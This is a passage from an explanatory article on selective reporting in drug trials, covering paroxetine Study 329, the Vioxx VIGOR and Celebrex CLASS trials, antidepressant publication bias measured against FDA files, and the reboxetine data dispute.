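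The team discussed some of the added outcomes, remission and the top improvement ratings, as possible measures in April 1997, six months before it unblinded the data and learned who had taken which drug. But another addition, the mood item from the interview, appears in no document until at least eight months after the unblinding. James McCafferty, a senior scientist at the company, later testified that the analysis had shown "a strong statistical trend and we were looking for corroborative evidence".

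The drafts then blurred the difference between planned and added outcomes. In the first draft, from December 1998, the writers called all eight reported outcomes "primary", and in later drafts they called them "depression-related". The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected the paper in October 1999, after a reviewer pointed out that the definitions of response and remission overlapped. In an April 2000 draft for the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry*, the writers deleted remission from the list of outcomes but kept its favourable result, which they put where readers would expect the result for response. When a reviewer asked them to state the primary outcomes, they named them but still did not say that paroxetine had failed on both.

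This substitution misled specialists. Jureidini and colleagues quote a 2007 review article that said the trial showed "significant efficacy on one of the two primary endpoints".

If the drug had no effect and the 27 outcomes were independent, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one would significantly favour it. But the outcomes overlap heavily, since remission is one way of responding and the mood item is part of the total Hamilton score. One good result therefore makes others more likely, so four successes are weaker evidence than they would be if the outcomes were independent.

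Chance may not explain all of the positive results, though. The Hamilton mood item had a p-value of 0.001, which is below the 0.0019 threshold set by a Bonferroni correction for 27 tests. This result could reasonably have been reported as a reason for another trial. But a single item is weak evidence that the drug was effective when the scale's total score showed no significant benefit.

The researchers also skipped a safeguard in their own plan, which allowed them to compare paroxetine directly with placebo only if a test of all three groups together found a significant difference. Le Noury and colleagues ran that test for the two primary outcomes and got p-values of 0.20 and 0.27, so the researchers should not have made the direct comparisons.

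### How suicidal behaviour became "emotional lability"

The choices that the company and the authors made about side effects favoured paroxetine too.

The company recorded most cases of suicidal thinking and self-harm as "emotional lability", a term that usually means rapid mood changes. The 2001 paper kept that label and reported fewer cases than the company had recorded. The table gives each count and the probability, from Fisher's exact test, that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between paroxetine and placebo.

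| Patients counted | Paroxetine (93) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) | Chance of such a gap by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal or self-injuring, 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 | 21% |
| Suicidal or self-injuring, company's 1998 report | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7% |
| Suicidal or self-injuring, 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 | 2% |
| Any serious adverse event, company's 1998 report | 11 | 5 | 2 | 2% |

The evidence of danger from the same trial therefore ranges from weak to statistically significant, depending on who classified the cases. Jureidini and colleagues found at least eight cases on paroxetine in the company's report, and estimated that finding the ones hidden under other labels would have taken a few minutes of reading.

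The way side effects were grouped also hid differences between paroxetine and placebo. The 2001 paper put psychiatric side effects in a "nervous system" category together with headache and dizziness, which were common in every group. Patients on paroxetine had 1.7 times as many events each in that category as patients on placebo, but 3.8 times as many when headache and dizziness were left out. The paper also listed only side effects that affected at least 5% of patients. Le Noury and colleagues point out that a problem such as agitation could fall below that threshold if doctors recorded it under several names.

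The reported causes of the serious events also changed. In a July 1999 draft, McCafferty wrote that worsening depression, emotional lability, headache and hostility "were considered related or possibly related to treatment". According to the published version, the treating doctors attributed only one patient's headache to paroxetine.

### The reanalysis and the original authors' defence

In 2013, researchers campaigning to correct misreported trials asked GSK whether it would correct any of its own. GSK did not offer to, and later wrote that the 2001 article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors" and that it was not false, fraudulent or misleading.

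Le Noury and colleagues then reanalysed the trial following the original plan, and concluded in 2015 that neither drug had worked better than placebo and that both had caused more harm. To study side effects, they needed about 77,000 pages of individual patient records, which GSK let them view only one page at a time through a remote computer system. They spent about a thousand hours on a third of the records and found side effects that the company had not copied into its report.

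Their efficacy figures matched the company's, so the dispute over efficacy is about which outcomes should count. Keller, Birmaher and colleagues (2016) defend the original choice in a reply also titled *Restoring Study 329*. They say the academic researchers, not the company, added the new outcomes before unblinding. By then, they say, specialists had concluded that the Hamilton scale was a poor measure of depression in young people.

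That could justify adding outcomes, but not the ones they added, because remission and the mood item with the lowest p-value both come from the Hamilton scale. It also doesn't explain why the remission result replaced the response result. The company's 1998 report refers to an analysis plan written about two months before the unblinding. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for the plan but never received it.

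Keller and colleagues are more persuasive about side effects. They object that the reanalysis used a newer coding system, covered the period when patients were coming off the drugs, and drew on a non-random third of the individual records. They also say the coders knew who had taken which drug, which Le Noury and colleagues deny. David Healy and Jon Jureidini, both members of the reanalysis team, had also worked for people suing GSK, Healy as an expert witness and Jureidini as a paid analyst for a law firm. They disclosed this work, but it is a reason for caution about judgements as delicate as whether a patient was suicidal.

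None of these objections applies to the company's own count of serious adverse events, which was 11 on paroxetine and two on placebo. Keller and colleagues also cite an analysis by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in which Study 329, taken by itself, showed no significant increase in suicidal thinking or behaviour. The 95% interval for the risk ratio ran from 0.42 to 33.21, so the data were compatible with anything from less than half the risk on placebo to 33 times that risk. When the FDA combined the trials of paroxetine and similar drugs in young people, the risk was about twice as high as on placebo, a significant increase.

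GSK's own description of the trial counts against the defence. In reply to an earlier letter from Keller and eight co-authors, Healy wrote that GSK had described Study 329 to the FDA in 2002 as a negative study, and that the FDA had agreed.

### Which statements were false

Jureidini and colleagues identify one plainly false statement in the article. The results section lists "response (i.e. primary outcome measure)" among four measures on which paroxetine beat placebo, but the article's own table gives a non-significant p-value of 0.11 for response. Paroxetine had beaten placebo on remission instead.

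The claim that Study 329's researchers chose their depression measures in advance is unproven for some of the four added measures and doubtful for the interview's mood item. The claim may have been an honest mistake about a long and disorderly process.

The conclusion that paroxetine is "effective" is harder to classify because it is about the drug rather than the trial. A drug can work even if one trial fails to show it, and Keller and colleagues say they took into account good evidence in adults. But a reader would take the conclusion as a summary of what the trial found, and it was not an accurate one.

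Other statements were true, or may have been, but left a false impression. The abstract described most side effects as not serious, which was accurate as a count, but 12% of patients on paroxetine had a serious one, compared with 2% on placebo. Doctors in the trial chose between five ratings, from "unrelated" to "related", so the sentence about the headache could be literally true if they had rated the other serious events only "possibly related". The abstract also listed response as a main outcome under its methods and gave the figure for remission under its results. Both entries were correct, but most readers would have assumed that they referred to the same outcome.

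The results table was accurate, and the journal's editors gave this as their reason for not retracting the article. Keller and colleagues say the failure on both primary outcomes was clear from the abstract and text. A careful reader could find the failure in the table, but the false sentence in the text contradicted the table, and busy doctors are more likely to read the abstract than to check p-values.

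Many of those doctors would also have trusted the 22 academic and company researchers named as authors. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* says that a writer at a medical communications company produced every draft with limited input from those researchers, and that the Study 329 article credited her only with "editorial assistance". Keller and his co-authors deny that anyone ghostwrote it.

### The legal aftermath

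GSK used the article to promote paroxetine, which the FDA had never approved for young people. In an August 2001 memo, it told its sales representatives that the drug had shown "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety" in depressed adolescents. The memo included only favourable results, and the company left the primary outcomes out of its letters to doctors who asked about the drug. In 2003, British and American regulators advised doctors not to prescribe it to anyone under 18.

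New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD) within the Context of the Trial Reporting System*, the suit accused GSK of suppressing and misreporting trial data, creating a false impression that the drug was safe and effective for depressed children. GSK denied withholding data and said that an increase in suicidal thinking and attempts became visible only when it analysed its nine trials in young people together.

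In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges brought by the US government. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* reports that the charges included unlawful promotion of paroxetine for adolescents. The government also alleged that GSK had "participated in preparing, publishing and distributing a misleading medical journal article". The settlement covered other matters too, so not all of the $3 billion was for Study 329.

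People sometimes overstate what the settlement established about the article. George Murgatroyd, a lawyer who has represented families of children who killed themselves after taking paroxetine, sent a letter titled *Formal Request for MEDLINE/PubMed Reevaluation* to the National Library of Medicine in March 2026. He treats GSK's guilty plea as a criminal conviction for misreporting the trial. Retraction Watch describes the claim about the article as an allegation, and a company can settle a case without admitting everything in it.

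The journal attached no notice to the article for 24 years. On September 8, 2025, Murgatroyd sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier, under the District of Columbia's consumer protection law. He argued that they were misleading the public by selling a fraudulent article, priced at $41.50 on the journal's website, and asked the court to order a retraction. On September 30, the journal published an expression of concern, a notice warning readers that an article is under review, but did not say what the concerns were. Murgatroyd and Jureidini believe the lawsuit prompted the notice. The timing supports this, but the journal would not comment.

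A judge dismissed the suit for lack of standing on March 24, 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026), he did so because Murgatroyd had not plausibly alleged that a journal article was a consumer good or service under that law. Murgatroyd may file the suit again with a different legal argument. The judge did not decide whether the article was misleading, and the journal had not yet announced the outcome of its review.

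### How common outcome switching was

Study 329 is unusual mainly because outsiders know so much about it. *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (Chan et al., 2004) compared the plans of about a hundred trials with the articles that reported them. According to Jureidini and colleagues' summary, the primary outcomes differed between plan and article in 62% of the trials. The articles adequately reported only half of the efficacy outcomes and 35% of the harm outcomes. Researchers were much more likely to report an efficacy outcome if it was statistically significant.

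A team may change an outcome for good reasons and neglect to mention it, so the 62% does not mean that most researchers were cheating. The link with statistical significance is stronger evidence of selection, because innocent changes and careless omissions should affect significant and nonsignificant results about equally. The COMPare project later found unreported outcome changes in leading medical journals too.

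A reader who compared only the primary outcomes might have missed the problem in Study 329, because the final version of the article named both of the planned ones. To find it, the reader would also have had to check the secondary outcomes and notice that the text contradicted the table.

Journal articles can omit harms that the company has disclosed elsewhere. Le Noury and colleagues cite work by Hughes, Cohen and Jaggi (2014) on 142 trials of six psychiatric drugs, each trial with both a summary and a journal article available. The summaries recorded 151 deaths, including 15 suicides. The articles left out 94 of the deaths and eight of the suicides.

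## Vioxx and Celebrex: harms outside the reporting window

The researchers in Study 329 changed which outcomes they reported. A company can also keep the same outcomes but choose when to stop counting them.

Suppose a company compares a new painkiller with an old one in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first six months, 10 people on the new drug and 20 on the old one get stomach ulcers, and five people in each group have heart attacks. In the next six months, the new drug's group has 25 more ulcers and 15 more heart attacks, and the old drug's group has 15 more ulcers and five more heart attacks. If the company stops counting at six months, it can truthfully report that the new drug's group had half as many ulcers and no extra heart attacks, even though over the full year that group had just as many ulcers and twice as many heart attacks.

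Choosing a trial's closing date after seeing the results also makes it easier to present a chance difference as a real one. If researchers compare two equally good drugs at ten evenly spaced dates, they have about a 19% chance of finding a significant difference at least once, instead of the usual 5% for a single comparison. Researchers therefore try to fix the closing date beforehand and demand stronger evidence at any earlier check.

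In VIGOR, its trial of the painkiller rofecoxib (sold as Vioxx), Merck set rules in advance for analyzing only one of the two kinds of harm that mattered. *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee*, Li's review for the FDA, describes the rules for stomach problems. Merck planned one early check and could stop the trial then only if the p-value was below 0.0059. Otherwise, it had to continue until at least 120 patients had confirmed stomach events. The original design had no separate analysis of heart attacks.

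### The three missing heart attacks

Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause ulcers and bleeding. Merck wanted to show that Vioxx was safer so the FDA would let it remove the standard stomach warning from the label. In 1999 it enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis at 301 centres in 22 countries. Half took naproxen, and half took Vioxx at twice the highest dose approved for long-term use. The median patient stayed in the trial for nine months.

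*Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Confirmed ulcers, bleeding and similar events had affected 56 patients on Vioxx and 121 on naproxen. The article also gave heart attack rates of 0.1% on naproxen and 0.4% on Vioxx, "relative risk, 0.2". *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) points out that the article gave the stomach risk of Vioxx relative to naproxen but the heart risk of naproxen relative to Vioxx. Reporting both the same way would have shown that heart attacks were more than four times as common on Vioxx.

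The 0.4% represented 17 heart attacks, but patients on Vioxx had 20 by the end of the trial. *Expression of Concern*, by the journal's editors (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), compares the two drugs with and without the other three heart attacks. The table adds the probability of a split at least this uneven arising by chance if the drugs were equally risky. "Lower-risk patients" are the 96% with no history of heart disease or stroke that would have called for aspirin under the FDA's criteria.

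| Patients and period | Heart attacks on Vioxx | Heart attacks on naproxen | Relative risk on Vioxx (95% interval) | Chance of such a split by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, to February 10, 2000 | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39–17.37) | 0.7% |
| All, to the end of the trial | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68–20.13) | 0.2% |
| Lower-risk, to February 10, 2000 | 9 | 4 | 2.25 (0.63–10.02) | 27% |
| Lower-risk, to the end of the trial | 12 | 4 | 3.00 (0.91–12.78) | 8% |

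The three heart attacks barely change the overall result. Patients on Vioxx had 0.73 heart attacks per 100 patient-years (one patient-year is one patient followed for one year) before the cut-off and 0.78 after it. The relative risk rose mainly because nobody on naproxen had a heart attack in the final weeks, and there was about an even chance of that happening anyway. The published relative risk of 0.2 would have stayed the same, since 4/17 and 4/20 both round to 0.2.

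The omission mattered more for lower-risk patients, because all three heart attacks were in that group. The authors had written that the difference in that group was not significant, which suggested that only people who should have been taking aspirin were in danger. With the three heart attacks included, the difference is still not significant, but it is much harder to dismiss.

### Who chose the cut-off

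NPR's *Timeline* (2007) describes how Merck came to use different closing dates for heart and stomach events. In November 1999, the trial's safety panel learned that 79 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. In December, the panel let the trial continue but asked Merck to plan an analysis of the heart results before the trial ended. Merck wanted to wait and combine them with results from other trials. In February 2000, Merck and the panel's chairman, Michael Weinblatt, agreed to analyse the heart problems reported by February 10. Merck kept counting stomach events for about another month.

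Weinblatt declared that month that he and his wife owned $72,975 of Merck stock, and he soon signed a contract to advise the company for 12 days at $5,000 a day. But he had pressed Merck for a prompt analysis that the company did not want, so it would be unfair to assume he chose the date to help Merck.

The authors refused the editors' request for a correction, replying in 2006 that the three heart attacks came after a "prespecified cutoff date". One of them, Thomas Schnitzer, told Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006) that researchers decide when to stop before they start and "don't change the rules later". He was by then running trials for a company that had recently made a deal with Merck. The editors countered that someone appeared to have picked the date shortly before the trial ended, and that using an earlier cutoff for heart problems than for stomach problems had skewed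 the results.

If Merck and Weinblatt agreed on the February 10 cutoff before that date, they could not have known who would have a heart attack after it. But they chose the date more than a year into the trial, when the panel already knew that heart problems were about twice as common on Vioxx. Stopping the count early would predictably leave fewer events and therefore weaker evidence of harm.

The authors could still have mentioned events that happened after the cut-off for the first analysis. On July 5, 2000, a Merck statistician sent a colleague a memo that included the three heart attacks. Both had co-written the article, and the team revised it twice after that without adding the heart attacks. The methods section did not mention the separate cut-off date, so readers had no reason to suspect that the authors had counted benefits for longer than harms.

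Schnitzer put the gap between the two dates at "two weeks or so". The editors put it at a month, which fits their estimates better, because the extra 383 patient-years in the Vioxx group come to about five weeks per patient. The two sides also disagree about a table deleted from the manuscript two days before submission. The editors say the deletion removed data on heart problems, while Schnitzer says the table was empty.

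### What the regulator knew and readers did not

Merck told the FDA about the three heart attacks by October 13, 2000, about six weeks before the article appeared, and the FDA put the full data on its website in February 2001. Schnitzer says the authors outside Merck learned of the heart attacks only after publication. The journal's editors noticed them in 2001 but assumed they had happened too late to include. The editors learned otherwise in November 2005, when lawyers in the Vioxx litigation showed an editor the July memo.

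The article left out the extra heart attacks and did not tell the doctors who relied on it that any were missing. According to Berman, the journal sold 929,000 reprints, mostly to Merck. He blames the editors for publishing the heart attack rates without asking for the numbers behind them. Curfman himself acknowledged that lax editing might have helped the authors make misleading claims.

The article's figure of 0.4% was correct up to February 10, but the rate for the whole trial was 0.5%. Since the authors gave no separate date for the figure, most readers would have taken it as the rate for the whole trial, which was wrong. The statement about lower-risk patients was true of heart attacks for either period.

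That statement also misled readers because the authors could have used a broader measure. Merck had sent the FDA an analysis of all serious events caused by blood clots, including strokes as well as heart attacks. Li reports that these events affected 45 patients on Vioxx and 19 on naproxen, a relative risk of 2.37. Among lower-risk patients, the relative risk was 1.89, with a p-value of 0.041. The difference in this group was therefore statistically significant on Merck's main measure of heart safety, but not on the one used in the article.

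This omission was probably more serious than leaving out the three heart attacks. Compared with the naproxen group, the Vioxx group had 21 fewer patients with a complicated stomach event, such as a perforation or severe bleeding, but 26 more with a serious clotting event. A doctor choosing between the drugs needed both numbers, and the article gave only the first. The editors later said that it should have given the two kinds of harm roughly equal space.

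### Whether naproxen protected the heart

The article attributed the difference in heart attacks to a protective effect of naproxen. *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2001), Merck's submission to the FDA's advisers, was more open that either naproxen had prevented clots or Vioxx had caused them, but argued for the first explanation. Laboratory studies showed that naproxen affects blood platelets much as aspirin does, and patients on naproxen had more bruising and nosebleeds. In Merck's other trials, heart problems were not significantly more common on Vioxx than on a placebo or other painkillers.

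The hypothesis that naproxen protected the heart was reasonable, but it was a weak basis for reassurance. If Vioxx was harmless to the heart, naproxen must have prevented about four in five heart attacks. Shari Targum, who reviewed the heart data for the FDA, noted that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported the theory. Berman adds that heart attacks on naproxen also increased during VIGOR, but this proves little because the figure is a running total, which cannot fall.

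VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not settle the question. At the advisers' meeting in February 2001, the cardiologist Steven Nissen suggested that naproxen explained at least part of the difference. Six months later, he and two colleagues published an analysis of the full data that cast serious doubt on that explanation.

### APPROVe and the withdrawal of Vioxx

The answer came from APPROVe, a trial of about 2,600 people that tested whether Vioxx could prevent colon polyps. It compared the drug with a placebo, so a protective effect of naproxen could not explain any difference between the groups. *Failing the Public Health*, a 2004 article by the cardiologist Eric Topol, reports that 3.5% of those on Vioxx had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9% on placebo. *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* gives the rate of all clotting events as 1.5 per 100 patient-years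 on Vioxx and 0.78 on placebo, or about one extra event a year for every 140 people taking the drug.

A harmful effect of that size could explain most of the difference in clotting risk between Vioxx and naproxen in VIGOR. The risk with Vioxx was 1.92 times the risk with placebo in the other trial, and 2.37 times the risk with naproxen in VIGOR. If Vioxx was as harmful in VIGOR as in the placebo trial, naproxen would have needed to lower the risk by only about a fifth to account for the rest. This is a rough estimate because the two trials had different patients.

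Merck withdrew Vioxx on September 30, 2004, after APPROVe's safety board recommended stopping the trial (Nissen 2006, *ADAPT*). An estimated 20 million Americans had taken it. NPR cites an estimate that the drug caused 88,000 heart attacks in the United States, 38,000 of them fatal. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* estimates about 100,000 heart attacks but about 10,000 deaths, so the number of deaths is especially uncertain.

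Merck and its critics then argued about another time window. The difference in APPROVe became significant only after 18 months, and Merck maintained that people who had taken Vioxx for less time were not at risk. In May 2006, outside researchers analysed the data and concluded that the risk began soon after patients started the drug. Billions of dollars were at stake, because many of the people suing Merck had taken Vioxx for less than 18 months.

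Few people had had heart attacks by 18 months, so the lack of a significant difference before then was poor evidence that the drug was safe for that long. Merck's position was also hard to reconcile with VIGOR, in which nobody took Vioxx for more than about 13 months and clotting events were still more than twice as common on Vioxx as on naproxen. Merck could explain that result only by again claiming that naproxen had prevented clotting events.

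In November 2007, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle thousands of lawsuits, without admitting fault. It had won three of the first six cases to reach trial and lost three.

Merck might have found the danger sooner by pooling its trials. Cardiovascular Business' *AIM* describes an analysis of 30 placebo-controlled trials of Vioxx, using data released through the litigation. The researchers concluded that Merck could have identified the risk nearly four years before it withdrew the drug. Around that time, Merck was assuring the FDA's advisers that its combined trials showed no significant difference.

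### CLASS: six months of a longer trial

Celecoxib, sold as Celebrex, is the same type of drug as Vioxx. In the CLASS trial, researchers tested whether it was easier on the stomach than two older painkillers, ibuprofen and diclofenac. The article on the trial appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* two months before the VIGOR article.

The published results of the Celecoxib Long-term Arthritis Safety Study (CLASS) covered only six months. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, the trial's authors concluded that patients on celecoxib had fewer ulcers after six months. They did not disclose that they already had the full twelve months of data, which showed no advantage over the older drugs.

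The reporting window mattered more in CLASS than in VIGOR, where adding the missing heart attacks makes a large difference slightly larger. Adding the missing months to CLASS removes the advantage its authors claimed. Merck and Weinblatt may have picked a date without knowing what would follow it, but the CLASS authors already knew the twelve-month results when they published the six-month ones.

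Researchers can have a good reason to prefer the earlier results. In her review of VIGOR, Li worried about the roughly 30% of patients who stopped treatment early. More patients on naproxen than on Vioxx stopped because of digestive trouble, and some might have been about to develop an ulcer. Losing such patients makes naproxen look safer than it is, and the problem can grow as a trial goes on. A similar pattern in CLASS would have justified emphasising the six-month results and explaining why, but not withholding the later ones.

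The FDA had the longer data, and its advisers discussed Celebrex the day before they discussed Vioxx. The journal's readers had only the six-month result. That result may have been accurate for that period, so the article could mislead them without containing a false number.

The claim about celecoxib may still have been right. *Patient-level pooled analysis of adjudicated gastrointestinal outcomes in celecoxib clinical trials* combined 52 trials with more than 51,000 patients and found significantly fewer serious stomach and bowel problems on celecoxib than on older anti-inflammatory painkillers. Many of those trials were not designed to study such problems, and the researchers sometimes had too little information to classify a case. Even if the advantage is real, the CLASS authors gave doctors a misleading reason to believe in it.

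## Antidepressant trials: the published record against the FDA's files

Study 329 and CLASS became notorious because outsiders obtained documents or data that few doctors ever see. To measure how much selective reporting distorts what doctors read about a whole class of drugs, researchers need a list of every trial, including those never published in a journal, rather than a few exposed cases.

Usually no such list exists. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal called this the "file drawer problem" in 1979. Sparks (2009), in *Prying Open the File Drawer*, describes the worst case Rosenthal imagined, in which journals contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance and the rest sit in researchers' drawers. Rosenthal later joined a team that used the FDA's files to find unpublished antidepressant trials.

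### What the FDA's files contain

A company that wants to sell a drug in America must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application, and specify beforehand how it will collect and analyse the data. It must then report the results using those methods and submit the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians reanalyse. A company therefore can't hide a registered trial from the FDA or switch its primary outcome unnoticed, even if it later tells doctors something different.

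*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 adult patients. Turner was a former medical reviewer at the agency. Colleagues had obtained the reviews of the eight older drugs through freedom of information requests, and the reviews of the other four were on the FDA's website. The team searched for a matching article on each trial and, when they found none, asked the manufacturer, eventually by certified letter.

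The table compares the FDA's judgement of each trial with what appeared in the journals. "Questionable" trials were neither positive nor clearly negative, for example because the drug failed on the primary outcome but did well on several secondary ones.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
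| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

In the published articles, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive, whereas the FDA judged only 38 of 74 trials (51%) to be positive.

The count of 23 unpublished trials is probably a little too high, because Turner and colleagues did not count articles that combined several trials as publication. They also looked only at drugs and doses that the FDA eventually approved, so their full record excludes any antidepressant that failed altogether.

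### Missing trials and misreported trials

Selective reporting distorted the published record in two ways. Of the 36 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, 22 were never published, and 11 were published in articles that made them look positive. In each of those 11 trials, the drug failed on the primary outcome, but the article presented a favourable result as if it were the main one, as the Study 329 article did. Nine of the articles left out the result for the planned primary outcome, and the other two gave it less prominence.

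One way to compare the two effects is to imagine a reader who sees only the published trials, but with the FDA's judgment of each. The last column gives the average *effect size*, the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores.

| What the reader sees | Positive trials | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|
| All trials, as the FDA judged them | 38 of 74 (51%) | 0.31 |
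| Published trials only, as the FDA judged them | 37 of 51 (73%) | 0.37 |
| Published trials only, as the journals reported them | 48 of 51 (94%) | 0.41 |

The missing trials raise the share of positive results by about 21 percentage points, and misreporting raises it by about 22 more. The split is less even if misreporting is counted first. If all 74 trials had been published but journals had still misreported the same 11, the share would have been 66%, so misreporting would account for 15 points and the missing trials for 28. The missing trials account for about 0.06 of the inflation in effect size, and the articles' reporting for about 0.04.

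Publishing every trial would therefore have removed only part of the bias. Someone would also have had to check each article against the trial's plan.

Journal readers had little chance of noticing that trials were missing. A common check is the funnel plot, which plots each trial's result against its size and tends to look lopsided if small, unfavourable trials are absent. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* presents these plots for the published trials of all 12 drugs, and none looked lopsided. The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients compared with 153, so a test for missing small trials could easily fail to detect their absence.

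### Exaggerated benefits from drugs that work

All 12 drugs still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined the FDA's data on every trial of each drug. But the average benefit was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data, and for individual drugs it was between 11% and 69% larger.

Half of the trials could miss statistical significance even though the drugs worked, because they were too small to detect such a modest effect reliably. With an effect size of 0.31 and 75 patients in each of two groups, a trial has about a 48% chance of a significant result. If the drugs had done nothing, about two of the 74 trials would have significantly favoured them by chance, but 38 did. These results are therefore far from Rosenthal's worst case.

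The exaggeration looks smaller in terms of individual patients. If scores follow a bell curve, a random patient on the drug does better than a random patient on placebo about 59% of the time with an effect size of 0.31, and about 61% of the time with the journals' figure of 0.41. But researchers who use the journals' figure to plan trials will make them too small. They need about 94 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.41. If the real effect is 0.31, a trial of that size has only a 57% chance of detecting it, and they would need about 164 per group to reach 80%.

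Researchers also dispute whether the real benefit is large enough to matter. *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* cites an analysis of 38 trials from the FDA's files in which the average advantage over placebo was less than two points on the Hamilton scale. By comparison, the planners of Study 329 had looked for a four-point advantage in teenagers. Ioannidis (2008) asked in *Effectiveness of antidepressants* whether the drugs' effectiveness was an "evidence myth". The drugs still outperform placebo when all the trials are counted, so the term better describes the 94% success rate in the journals.

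### What improved with newer drugs

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA's files held 30 trials with 13,747 patients, and the agency again judged half of the trials positive.

All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) appeared with their unfavourable results stated plainly, up from 11% for the older drugs. (The update counts 4 of 37 older trials as openly reported, while the 2008 paper counted 3 of 36.) The inflation of the average effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05. It disappeared when the researchers included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, but those doses tend to have done well in trials, so companies had less to hide.

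The remaining bias came entirely from two drugs. The FDA's files on vilazodone contained two positive trials and five negative ones. Journals published both positive trials but none of the negative ones, so the drug's effect size was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the files.

One negative trial of the other drug, desvenlafaxine, was never published, and two more were published only in a combined article that reported a positive result. Pooling the two trials increased statistical power, but not enough on its own to make the result significant. When the researchers pooled them using the method the FDA had treated as primary, the effect size was 0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.28. The article had used a different method to account for patients who dropped out. It reported that neither trial was significant by itself, but only on the fifth page of its results section.

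For the two newest drugs, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, the researchers found no bias of either kind. This is encouraging, but the evidence of a general change is weaker than the jump from 11% to 47% suggests. A company often has one publication strategy for all its trials of a drug, so the 15 unfavourable trials may reflect only about four independent decisions. New rules on registering trials, lawsuits and bad publicity all came between the two groups of drugs, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

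### Reboxetine

The missing data made a real benefit look bigger for the 12 older drugs, but they changed the overall verdict on the antidepressant reboxetine. European countries including Britain and Germany approved reboxetine from 1997 onward, but the FDA declined to approve it in 2001, according to *Finding studies on reboxetine* (Wieseler, McGauran and Kaiser, 2010).

All three worked at IQWiG, a German institute that assesses treatments for the country's health insurance system. IQWiG asks companies for a complete list of their trials before it will use any unpublished data, because a company could create a new bias by choosing which unpublished trials to share. In *Pfizer conceals study data* (2009), IQWiG reported that Pfizer, which sold reboxetine, had repeatedly refused to provide such a list. The institute had found at least 16 trials on its own but lacked key information for nine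 of them. Pfizer responded that it had made "sufficient data available", according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Pfizer concealing reboxetine data, says IQWiG* (2009). IQWiG declined to judge the drug without the missing data. After this became public, Pfizer supplied most of it.

*Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression* (Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues, 2010) analysed 13 trials with 4,098 patients. Data on 74% of the patients had not been published before. The table shows what the unpublished data added. SSRIs are the most commonly prescribed type of antidepressant.

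| Outcome | Published trials | Unpublished trials | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered from depression: reboxetine v placebo | 48% v 27% | 42% v 41% | 43% v 39% |
| Recovered from depression: reboxetine v SSRIs | 50% v 51% | 45% v 52% | 46% v 52% |
| Quit because of side effects: reboxetine v placebo | 10% v 10% | 12% v 5% | 12% v 6% |

In the published trials, reboxetine looked much better than placebo, about as good as SSRIs and no harder to tolerate than placebo. In the full data, its advantage over placebo was no longer significant, it was significantly worse than SSRIs, and significantly more patients quit because of side effects. The favourable 48% came from a single published trial, the only one of the 13 that the researchers rated at high overall risk of bias. Eyding and colleagues concluded that reboxetine was "ineffective and potentially harmful". Official British treatment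 guidelines, based on published studies, had described it as better than placebo and as effective as other antidepressants.

Britain's drug regulator, the MHRA, rejected Eyding and colleagues' conclusion. Its report *Reboxetine* (2011) describes a European review of 11 placebo-controlled trials, four more than Eyding and colleagues had used to assess response to treatment. The review found a statistically significant odds ratio for response of 1.47, compared with their nonsignificant 1.24. In a shorter notice, also titled *Reboxetine* (2011), the agency objected that they had excluded one trial from their response calculation as an outlier but had still used it to assess side effects.

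That criticism is fair. The omitted trial had only 52 patients with usable results, but 20 of 27 responded on reboxetine and 5 of 25 on placebo. Adding it back using the German team's method would raise the odds ratio to about 1.38, with a 95% interval from about 1.00 to 1.89. Whether reboxetine did significantly better than placebo therefore depends on one small trial. The German team had better grounds for excluding two of the other trials that the European review added, since they lasted four weeks and the team had required at least six.

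The MHRA called the two results "fairly similar", and both are far below the 2.47 in the published trial that Eyding and colleagues counted. The dispute is therefore about whether the remaining benefit is small or zero. The European review found a benefit only in severe depression, but it split the patients by severity after the overall analysis, and only two trials had patients varied enough to compare. It also measured effectiveness only against placebo, so it does not address the finding that SSRIs worked better. Reboxetine was still listed in Britain in 2025, according to emc's *Edronax 4mg Tablets*.

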